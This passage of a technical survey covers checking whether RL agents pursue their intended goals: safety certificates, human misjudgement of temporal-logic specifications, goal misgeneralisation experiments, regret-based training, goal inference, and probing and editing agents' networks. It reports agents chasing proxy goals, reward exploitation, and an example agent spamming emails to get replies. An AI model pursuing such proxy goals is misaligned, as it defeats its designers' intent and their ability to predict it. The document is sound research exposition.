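If such a function exists, the agent reaches the target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least p. For p = 0.95, V has to be at least 20 in every unsafe state. V is like the money of a gambler who starts with at most 1 euro, cannot go into debt and plays only games that lose money on average. The gambler's chance of ever having 20 euros is at most 1/20, because a higher chance would mean an average of more than 1 euro. The agent therefore enters an unsafe state with probability at most 5%. It also cannot avoid both the target and the unsafe states forever, since V would then keep falling on average until it was negative.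 So the agent reaches the target with probability at least 95%.

For a small example, take a robot on a row of squares, with the target at position 0 and lava at position 5. The robot starts at position 1. Its policy moves it one square towards the target with probability 0.8 and one square towards the lava with probability 0.2. A possible certificate is V(x) = 2ˣ⁻¹:

| Position | 0 (target) | 1 (start) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (lava) |
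|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V now | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Expected V after the next step | | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 | |

V is 16 in the lava, so the robot reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/16, or about 94%. The true probability is 99.7%. With V(x) = 3ˣ⁻¹, the bound improves to 98.8%. A certificate gives only a lower bound, and failing to find one doesn't show that the policy is unsafe.

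For a neural policy, nobody can guess a suitable V. The usual method, which *VeRecycle* (2025) describes as the state of the art, is to train a second network to be the certificate:

1. **Learn.** Training adjusts V until it meets the conditions in a sample of states.
2. **Verify.** A second program checks all the states in between. It divides the region into small cells and calculates how much V could change within each one.
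3. **Repeat.** If the conditions might fail in a cell, the program adds states from that cell to the training sample.

Žikelić and colleagues can also train the policy along with the certificate, or adjust an existing policy that fails the check. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) keeps the policy fixed and improves the verification step with tighter bounds on how fast V can change.

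As with shields for continuous systems, the number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables, which limits the method to small systems. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, note that earlier methods mostly handled only a few variables. The examples in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024), for instance, had two. Kong and colleagues build verification into training by using a loss that adds up the worst possible violation in each cell, so V is a valid certificate once the loss reaches zero. Their method worked on systems with up to five variables.

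For larger systems, with up to ten variables so far, they check randomly sampled states instead of cells. This gives a weaker guarantee that, with high confidence, V meets the conditions everywhere except in a small part of the region, and nobody knows where that part is. The proof that the agent reaches its target needs the conditions to hold there too, and a policy might steer the agent into it.

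Until recently, these certificates could give probability bounds only for reaching a target, avoiding danger or both. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extended them to goals such as F G green by defining V on both the system's state and the state of a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. The paper's algorithms require both the system and the policy to be expressible with polynomial inequalities, which excludes most neural networks.

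All these methods also need correct equations for the system and its noise. Even a 64 × 64 greyscale camera image has 4,096 variables, so for now certificates suit policies that receive a few measurements, such as position and speed.

### Whether the formula matches the intention

Every check so far assumes the formula is correct, so somebody has to check the formula itself. Researchers often call temporal logic interpretable and assume that people can do this. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, none of which had been tested on anyone but the authors.

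They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. A case consisted of a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with numerical conditions and time limits. Participants had to decide whether the blue team would win with every plan that satisfied the specification, whether some such plan would let blue lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the specification. They saw the specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

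On average, participants judged 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A designer who does the same with a goal model will approve formulas that permit something harmful.

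People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred the English text to the formulas and trees, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy.

The task was new to all the participants, and people with practice in auditing rules might do better. It was also harder than reading a formula, because participants had to consider every plan that satisfied the formula. Students and researchers trained in LTL were more accurate in an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues, where they only had to decide whether one given trace satisfied a formula. But when Siu and colleagues reanalysed those data, participants had again found mismatches harder to recognise than matches. A designer approving a goal model has to consider every trace that the formula allows, since the agent may produce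 any of them.

Siu and colleagues propose three remedies, which they have not yet tested. Designers could see examples of behaviour alongside the specification, choose between several specifications instead of approving one, or work with the specification translated into a more convenient form. Translation into plain language seems the least promising by itself, because the English text didn't help in their experiment.

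Examples and comparisons could work well together. Given two formulas, a program can search for a trace that satisfies one but not the other. For ¬lava U target and G ¬lava, it might find

{at target} → {lava}

A designer who meant "never touch lava" only has to decide whether this trace is acceptable to see that the first formula is wrong. The bias towards approval should matter less here, because the program has already found the problematic case.

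Example traces don't show anything the propositions leave out. For the robot that moves a mug, if no proposition describes nearby objects, a trace in which the robot knocks over a vase looks the same as one in which it doesn't.

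## When a competent agent pursues a different goal

Even if the formula is correct, the reward matches it, and the agent collects nearly all the reward available in training, the agent may use its skills for something else when the situation changes. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Researchers had discussed related concerns informally since at least 2016, and two works from 2019, one by Hubinger and colleagues and one by Mikulik, were perhaps the first to distinguish it explicitly from a loss of competence. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Shah, Varma and colleagues coined the name in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and extended the idea to systems trained without reinforcement learning.

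### Wrong reward, lost competence or wrong goal

In one example, Shah and colleagues use an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. The agent moves through a 3D landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It earns a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it receives its past rewards as an input. In training, a second player often accompanies it and visits the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow this player and to remember the order after the player disappeared.

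The researchers then flipped the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead replaced the helpful player with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around all the obstacles, was penalised repeatedly, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. The reward had been correct throughout, and the agent could have noticed the penalties and started looking for the right order.

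Only the second result is goal misgeneralisation. A flawed reward would look different again:

| Failure | Reward in the new situation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | High | Competent, but not what the designer wanted |
| Lost competence | Low | Incoherent |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Low | Competent, in pursuit of another goal |

More training or a larger network may restore lost competence, but can make goal misgeneralisation worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans using a model of its environment and a biased estimate of what is rewarding. If a designer improves only the model, the agent gets better at reaching the wrong goal.

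Langosco and colleagues distinguish competent from incoherent behaviour by asking whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of a goal or by a fixed rule for reacting to neighbouring squares. They tested this method on simulated paths in a 20 by 20 grid. It assigned a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's former location came from a goal-directed agent, compared with 7% for a path that wandered until it happened to hit a memorised route. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent could achieve the intended goal in the new situation, at least after a little extra training.

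### The coin at the end of the level

A well-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents in levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

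The training levels varied a great deal, so the agents had not memorised a route. But in all 100,000 levels, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward.

When the researchers moved the coin in 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 levels, goal misgeneralisation fell greatly, and it fell further when they moved the coin more often. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that the coin didn't have to move far. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level also found it when it was placed elsewhere.

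An agent can still hit the coin by accident on its way to the end, so both groups measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Langosco and colleagues found that even agents that had never seen a moved coin in training missed a visible coin slightly less often than an invisible one, so they may not have ignored it completely. In the replication, such an agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not.

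A little variety in training doesn't always help so much. In another experiment, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the trained mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When Langosco and colleagues instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner in training, the mouse still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

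These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but we can learn little from them about how often it does. The researchers chose environments where they expected it, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge the same about many of their own examples. The agent that followed the wrong player is stronger evidence, because its makers had not designed it to fail this way.

### When the proxy is almost as good in training

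Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalize the CoinRun result. They call each possible layout of the environment a level and compare a true goal with a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. For instance, when the coin is at the end of the level, the best way to reach the end is also the best way to get the coin. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than C.

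Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after training, when the agent is in use. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Since training rarely finds the very best policy, any policy whose average return is within ε of the best counts as near-optimal. The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy that is near-optimal in training and optimal for the proxy in use, and whose true return in use falls short of the best by more than

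β · C

Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the tolerance ε is 0.02, C is 0.5, and the agent meets only distinguishing levels in use. Take a policy that always pursues the proxy:

| | Share of distinguishing levels | Loss compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.01 | At most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |
| Use | 1 | More than 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

The loss in training is at most 0.01 because the policy loses nothing in 99% of levels and at most 1 in each of the rest. This is within the tolerance of 0.02, so someone who looked only at the training score would accept the policy. If the best policy earned 0.9 in every level, this one would earn at least 0.89 in training and less than 0.4 in use.

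The proxy is easier to detect when training includes a larger share of distinguishing levels. The policy loses more than 0.5 in each of them, so once they make up 4% of training, its average loss exceeds 0.02 and it no longer counts as near-optimal. Between 2% and 4%, whether it counts as near-optimal depends on how much it loses in those levels.

The theorem proves only that a bad policy can pass, and training might well produce a good one that also passes. Which one it produces depends on what the network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect the network to learn a proxy instead of the true goal when the proxy uses simpler features or provides feedback more often.

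### Training on the levels where the agent loses most

The usual way to train on many levels is to draw them at random from a fixed distribution, which researchers call domain randomisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing levels by regret instead. The regret of a policy in a level is the best possible return there minus the return that the policy gets. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on those. The aim is to find

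π* = arg min max G(π, Λ)

where the minimum is over policies π, the maximum is over level distributions Λ, and G is the average regret.

The proxy policy from the last example has regret above 0.5 in distinguishing levels, so an adversary could push its average regret above 0.5 by concentrating on those levels. A policy that is optimal in every level has a regret of 0 whatever the adversary does. With ε = 0.02, training must find a policy whose worst average regret is at most 0.02, which rules out the proxy policy. The second theorem follows almost immediately, because a policy that has average regret of at most ε under the worst distribution also has average regret of at most ε under the one it meets in use, even if that contains only distinguishing levels. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in; otherwise the guarantee is somewhat weaker.

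An adversary that looked for levels with low returns could choose mazes with no path to the cheese, where every policy gets 0 and the agent learns nothing. Regret in these mazes is also 0, so an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to choose them.

The researchers tested the idea in three mazes on a 15 by 15 grid, with the share of distinguishing levels ranging from 0.001% to 10%:

- **Cheese in the corner.** The mouse must reach the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner.
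- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- **Keys and chests.** The mouse needs a key for each chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. Most levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

They compared domain randomisation with two kinds of adversary. One keeps a collection of high-regret levels and replays them. The other also makes small random changes to these levels to create similar ones. The adversary needs the best possible return in each level, which it either estimates from the highest return the agent has achieved there or calculates exactly by solving the maze.

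| Environment | Domain randomisation | Training by regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Fails below about 10% | All versions work at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Fails below about 1% | Works at some shares where randomisation fails |
| Keys and chests | Fails below about 10% | The editing adversary works with exact regret, but does worse than randomisation with estimated regret |

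With exact regret, the editing adversary worked in all three environments at every nonzero share tested. The failure in the last row comes from estimating regret. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent that wastes time on keys rarely achieves a high return there by chance. The adversary then underestimates the possible return and moves on to other levels.

These results also make it unwise to rely on the 2% figure from CoinRun. Domain randomisation needed about 1% in one maze and about 10% in the other two, which a designer could hardly have predicted.

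Training by regret assumes that someone can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward in those levels is correct. The adversary could not find such levels when the training distribution contained none and its edits could not create them. When the researchers allowed edits that could move the cheese away from its usual place, training could succeed even if the original distribution had no distinguishing levels. The assumption about the reward is more of a problem, because distinguishing levels are rare, and rare cases are where a designer is most likely to have made a mistake in the reward.

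In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper that shares the game's name, an agent trained on levels with the coin at the end and then continued learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no reward information. The paper reports that this agent generalised to the correct goal, though it still needed access to levels with moved coins.

### Whether an explicit goal model helps

In CoinRun, specifying the goal as the formula F coin would not have prevented the failure. A reward machine built from this formula gives a reward when the agent touches the coin, as the game already does, so the training data would be the same. An agent pursuing the proxy goal would still have earned all the same rewards.

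A subgoal may even become the proxy that the agent pursues. In their own version of keys and chests, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it had. Collecting a key had never brought a reward by itself. A reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for each key would presumably create a stronger incentive to treat keys as the goal.

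A designer can also give the policy its goal as an input. Giulio Starace's 2023 master's thesis, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention among attempts to reduce goal misgeneralisation, investigates whether plain-language descriptions of the task can steer an agent towards the right goal. The approach is plausible because the word "coin" gives the network an additional cue to attend to coins, but only if training teaches the network to use the word.

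If every episode comes with the instruction "get the coin", a network can ignore the instruction and do just as well, because it never changes. Now suppose the instruction is "get the gem" in half of the episodes, with the coin always on the right and the gem always on the left. The agent has to use the instruction, but it can treat "coin" as "go right" and "gem" as "go left" and still succeed in every training level. An agent that does this will get the gem when told to get the coin if someone swaps the two objects.

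Training therefore has to vary the instruction, and vary the objects independently of it. Hindsight relabelling should help with location, because it trains the policy on targets wherever the agent ended up. The simplified observations in GenZ-LTL should help with colour, because they leave out which colour the policy is pursuing. Neither method was designed to prevent goal misgeneralisation, and the published experiments don't test for it.

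A goal model is more clearly useful for correcting the reward in unfamiliar levels. A labelling function that recognises the coin anywhere can provide the correct reward for any level that an adversary creates. This only moves the problem to the labelling function, though, if that function is itself a network trained only on coins next to walls.

### Tests that separate a proposition from its companions

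A goal model also gives the designer a list of things to vary. For each proposition, the designer asks what else was always true in training when this proposition was true, then builds levels in which one is true without the other. For example, in two keys, the agent was always in the bottom right room when "at target" was true.

| Proposition | Usual companion | Test level | Intended goal | Proxy goal |
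|---|---|---|---|---|
| At target | Being in the bottom right room | A second room at the top left contains the target, and the bottom right room is empty | Enters the top left room | Searches the bottom right room |
| Holds a key | A door of the same colour exists | No yellow door, and the yellow key is closer | Fetches the green key | Picks up the nearest key |
| Holds yellow key | Having picked up something yellow | A yellow ball lies near the agent | Ignores the ball | Goes to the ball first |
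| Yellow door open | Having fetched the yellow key | The yellow door is open from the start | Depends on the designer | Fetches the key anyway |

The last test has no correct answer until the designer decides whether the key is required, so it is better to decide this before running the test.

The two-room test needs a new label, "in the bottom right room", which the goal model does not need. A runtime monitor can then check the agent's behaviour against both the intended formula and one for the proxy, F(in bottom right room). If the agent reaches the target without entering the bottom right room, its behaviour fits the intended goal. If it opens the bottom right room and searches there until time runs out, its behaviour fits the proxy. An agent that gets into neither room may be unable to handle the new layout.

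The test therefore needs a control that uses the same two-room grid but puts the target at the bottom right. An agent that succeeds in the control and fails when the target moves can evidently handle two rooms, so the layout alone does not explain its failure. The designer should run many such pairs, because each test needs enough episodes of its own to support a statistical conclusion.

For a goal-conditioned policy, the designer can first run an even simpler test by starting two episodes from the same layout, one with the goal "yellow key" and the other with "green key". If the agent fetches the nearer key both times, it is ignoring the goal, so there is no point in asking how it interprets the goal.

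One test may not be enough to identify the proxy. Moving the coin in CoinRun showed that the agents were not pursuing the coin, but they could have been heading for either the right-hand end or the wall there. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these goals by adding a wall that the agent could walk through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right.

In the same experiment, they examined the critic, a second network that estimates how valuable each state is and guides the policy's training. Its values were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. So the critic and the policy had learned different proxies, and a designer who examined only the critic would have mispredicted the agent's behaviour.

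Sometimes the feature that accompanies the goal in training is a colour or a shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. This is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to reach lines, and the training reward was consistent with either goal. A goal model makes that intention explicit if its proposition is "at a line" rather than "at the yellow thing".

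An agent can also learn the wrong goal because its training episodes are too short. In a grid world from Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters, which make it lose points. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around, so they learned to value shields. When these agents ran for 200 steps in the same environment, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem. A designer of the two-keys environment who plans to let the agent continue after 300 steps should test that as well.

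The number of tests stays manageable if each level separates one companion from its proposition. Ten companions then require ten kinds of level, while testing every combination would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But an agent might rely on two companions at once and look correct as long as either is present, so at least some combinations are worth testing.

The bigger limitation is that the goal model contains only the propositions, so somebody has to think of the features that accompany them. A program could search the training episodes for features that nearly always accompany a proposition, and it would find the bottom right room at once. However, many features never vary in training, and as Shah and colleagues point out, we cannot anticipate all the ones that will change later.

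If an agent fails the test, the obvious fix is to add levels like the test levels to the training distribution, or to let a regret-maximising adversary make the edits that produced them. The next test then needs different levels. If the target was always in one of two rooms during the new training, an agent that passes the old test may have learned only to check both rooms.

### Reading the fault in a decision tree

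Tests would matter less if the designer could read the policy. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree as the policy instead of a neural network. Each branching point in the tree checks a simple condition, such as whether a certain square in front of the agent contains lava, and each path ends in an action.

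The case study uses DistShift, another Minigrid environment, in which the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal square. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved this level consistently, but reading it showed that it had no rule for going to the goal. It avoided stepping into lava and kept an empty square on the agent's left, so the agent followed the wall, which happened to lead to the goal.

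The agent got stuck when the goal and the lava were then moved to random positions. Neural policies failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this from their weights. A new tree trained with random positions had rules for avoiding walls and lava and for recognising and entering the goal square, and it solved the new levels.

This is a good example of how people can find a fault by reading a policy, before any test. It is less clear whether the fault was goal misgeneralisation. An agent that gets stuck hasn't competently reached another goal, so it may have lost its competence, by the definitions of Langosco and Shah. The researchers also knew what to look for, because the environment's makers had designed it to test for misgeneralisation.

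The tree was readable because it was small and its inputs were already symbols, such as "lava on this square". SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes after pruning. They did worse than networks on harder control tasks, such as a simulated moon landing where the tree scored −57 and the network 241.

A designer could instead train a network and then fit a tree to its behaviour, but the tree may not copy that behaviour faithfully. On a pendulum swing-up task, the network scored −191, while two trees fitted to it scored −854 and −1,251. Reading either tree would have revealed little about the network. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026), which includes the same case study, adds that one well-known method for fitting trees to networks produces trees with about 1,000 nodes, which a program can verify but which are too large for a person to understand.

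### Language-model agents

For language-model agents, we often do not know how the training reward would have scored the behaviour in question, so we cannot tell goal misgeneralisation from exploitation of the reward. InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had trained mostly on harmless questions and learned to be informative even when the answer was harmful. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness before harmlessness, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward was wrong. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. The difficulty remains in more recent work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built on language models, lists the two failures separately but gives illustrations instead of experiments. Its example of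 goal misgeneralisation is an agent that sends spam to get more replies to its emails. This agent exploited its reward if training rewarded replies, but learned a proxy goal if training rewarded useful correspondence, which had brought replies.

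## Inferring the agent's goal from behaviour and from the network

A test can distinguish between an agent that seeks the target and one that seeks the bottom right room only if somebody has thought of the room as a possible goal. A designer can also start from the trained policy, work out which goal model would explain it, and compare that model with the written one. Some researchers infer the goal model from behaviour alone, while others examine the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

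### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would make recorded behaviour optimal, or nearly so. Ng and Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. The main difficulty is that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

Take a mouse in the middle of a corridor with squares 1 to 5. In every recorded episode the cheese is on square 5 and the mouse goes right. One candidate reward is 1 for reaching the cheese, and another is 1 for reaching square 5. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values in the middle square are:

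| Cheese on | Candidate reward | Q(left) | Q(right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 5 | Cheese | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Square 5 | Right-hand end | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Square 1 | Cheese | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Square 1 | Right-hand end | 0.73 | 0.90 |

As long as the cheese stays on square 5, the two rewards agree everywhere, so even a million recorded episodes could not distinguish them, although a single episode with the cheese on square 1 would.

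Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the shaping bonus from Ng, Harada and Russell, doesn't change the best policy in any level, so there is no need to tell these versions apart. A reward of 0 everywhere also fits the agent's behaviour, but only because it makes all behaviour optimal, so it doesn't help predict what the agent will do. The dangerous cases are proxy goals, such as reaching the end of the corridor.

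### Inferring a reward machine

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) recovers a whole reward machine, including its labelling function, from an agent's behaviour on tasks with several stages. Prob-IRM learned its machine from noisy labels and a record of whether each episode succeeded. The new method uses only the states the agent passed through and how likely it was to take each action.

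Suppose an agent stands on the same square in two episodes. In one it tends to turn towards the coffee machine, in the other towards the desk. If its policy depends only on the square and the machine state, the machine state must differ. The method builds on this:

1. **Collect the differences.** The program compares the agent's action probabilities after different histories that end in the same place. Wherever they differ, the two histories must lead to different machine states.
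2. **Search for a machine.** A constraint solver looks for transitions and labels that keep all these pairs of histories apart. The labels sort the squares into groups that the machine treats alike.
3. **Ask a useful question.** Many machines may still fit. The program takes a sample of them and looks for a pair of longer histories that about half of the machines send to the same state and half to different states. It then checks what the agent does after each history. If the behaviour differs, about half of the sampled candidates drop out.
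4. **Repeat.** The program moves on to longer histories until the remaining machines differ only in the names of their states and labels.

An existing method can then fill in the rewards.

Shehab and colleagues prove that histories longer than |S|·u² steps add no information, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the largest number of machine states allowed. For a 4 by 4 grid and four machine states, this limit is 16 × 4² = 256 steps. In practice, much shorter histories were enough. For a robot that patrolled four areas of such a grid in a fixed order, using every history of up to nine steps produced 414 million pairs, which identified the correct machine. With well-chosen questions, the program needed about 290,000 pairs and found the correct machine in 29 of 30 trials, using histories of up to 13 steps. Random questions left an average of 378 candidate machines.

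An inferred machine is easy to compare with a written one. If the coffee agent had learned only to go to the desk, its behaviour would never depend on whether it had visited the coffee machine, so the inferred machine would have no state for "has coffee".

However, the method needs the exact action probabilities after each history, and it assumes that the agent is optimal for some reward machine. Shehab and colleagues describe it as a foundation and not yet a practical tool. The method also doesn't show what the inferred labels mean. In their warehouse task, the pickup point was always in the bottom right square, so the label could stand for the pickup point or for the square, and someone would have to move the pickup point to find out which.

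### Measuring how well a goal predicts the actions

Inverse reinforcement learning returns a reward function even for an agent that moves at random. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how strongly an agent's behaviour indicates that it has a goal. The paper defines a policy as goal-directed towards a utility function U to the extent that we can predict its actions better than chance by assuming that it is optimising U.

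The prediction has to allow for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly. For a single decision, it gives action a the probability

π_β(a | s) = exp(β · U(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · U(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. With β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The measure uses the β that fits best:

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ]

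Here n is the number of actions, and the average is over what the agent actually does. For a sequence of decisions, the terms are summed, and a version of the Q-value replaces U.

In the paper's example, the cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and a mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. U is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best fit is β = log 2, which predicts the right direction with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The score is

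0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because β may be negative. Telling whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding the cheese therefore requires a separate check.

The same formula shows how a proxy goal can hide:

| Episodes | Mouse | Score for "cheese" | Score for "right-hand end" |
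|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese always on the right | Either mouse | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cheese on either side | Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Cheese on either side | Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 |

If nobody knows the goal, a program can search a set of utility functions for the one that scores highest. The result depends heavily on the set. If it includes utilities defined on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because a utility function that rewards exactly what the agent does predicts all of its behaviour. If the set omits the agent's actual goal, the score may be misleadingly low. A sensible starting set is the propositions in the goal model and the companions that the designer can think of.

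The measure also does not reliably separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a target only through an intermediate variable, the agent scores at least as high for that variable as for the target. An agent that fetches a key only to get through a door can therefore score as high for having the key as for getting through the door. To tell which is the goal, a designer needs a situation in which the key is useless, such as one where the door is already open.

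So far the measure has worked only in small experiments, including one on a 4 by 10 grid. It requires running various policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may become impractical in large environments.

### What a probe can show

A researcher with access to the network can look for a proposition directly in its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the activations g of one layer and predicts, say, the colour of the nearest key. For each possible answer k, it learns a list of weights w_k, then picks the answer with the highest w_k · g. A good researcher also trains a probe on the raw observation, because if that probe does just as well, the network may have added nothing to what the observation already provides.

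Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. The activations could contain the key's colour because the image does, while the later layers do not use it and send the agent to whichever key is closer.

An intervention tests whether the policy uses the information. The researcher adds w_k to the activations while the agent is running,

g′ = g + w_k

and checks whether the agent now acts as if k were true. Adding a random vector of the same size serves as a control, since any large disturbance might change the behaviour. The two kinds of evidence don't always agree. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) recalls that an earlier team had struggled to intervene on the features that linear probes had found in such networks.

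### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the mouse networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always within the top right 5 by 5 squares. They ran the mouse in about 5,200 mazes where the cheese lay outside this region and the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71% of these mazes and went for the corner in many of the others.

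A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 map of the maze. Eleven of these channels had high values wherever the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected the agent's moves, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with those from a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 40% figure somewhat understates the effect, since the mouse may need to take the same turn for two different cheese locations.

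They also raised just one of the 32,768 activations in that layer, at a position they chose. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this by averaging the probability of each correct move along the path to a chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.65 when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked even better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

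### Reading and changing a plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Some networks play it well without a built-in planning program. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines one such network, which processes each observation three times before it acts.

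They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if either ever happened. Both lie in the future, so the observation doesn't contain them, and probes on the activations did far better than probes on the observation. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when they made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

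For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long way for the agent to walk, and 200 with a short and a long way to push a box. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The ranges cover the network's three layers:

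| Route to change | Vectors from trained probes | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on average, but their results varied widely between vectors. In the last layer, the difference is clear for both kinds of route (99% versus 28%, and 81% versus 4%).

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how a Sokoban network plans. Certain channels each represent a direction, and a high value at a square means that a box there will move that way. The weights between these channels extend a route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, which lets another route form.

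A monitor could use decoded plans to warn a designer before the agent moves, for example if the goal model has selected the yellow key but the decoded route leads to the green one. The plan doesn't show why the agent is heading somewhere, though, because a route to the bottom right room looks the same whether the agent is after the target or the room.

### When reward teaches the network to track progress

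A network that isn't given the state of a reward machine has to infer its progress through the task from its observations. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tested whether training for reward is enough to produce this inference.

In each task, a hidden automaton reads a sequence of symbols. The agent picks about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state. The agent sees every symbol but never the automaton's state. In the parity task, for example, the full sequence must contain an even number of 1s. Allchin knew the automaton, and so could calculate the best possible reward and train a probe to read the true state from the network. A separate test confirmed that the same kind of network could track the state when trained to do only that.

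Agents trained on the parity task with a weak algorithm did no better than random play, and the probe did not detect the state. A stronger algorithm improved both the agents' play and the probe's results, but only partly.

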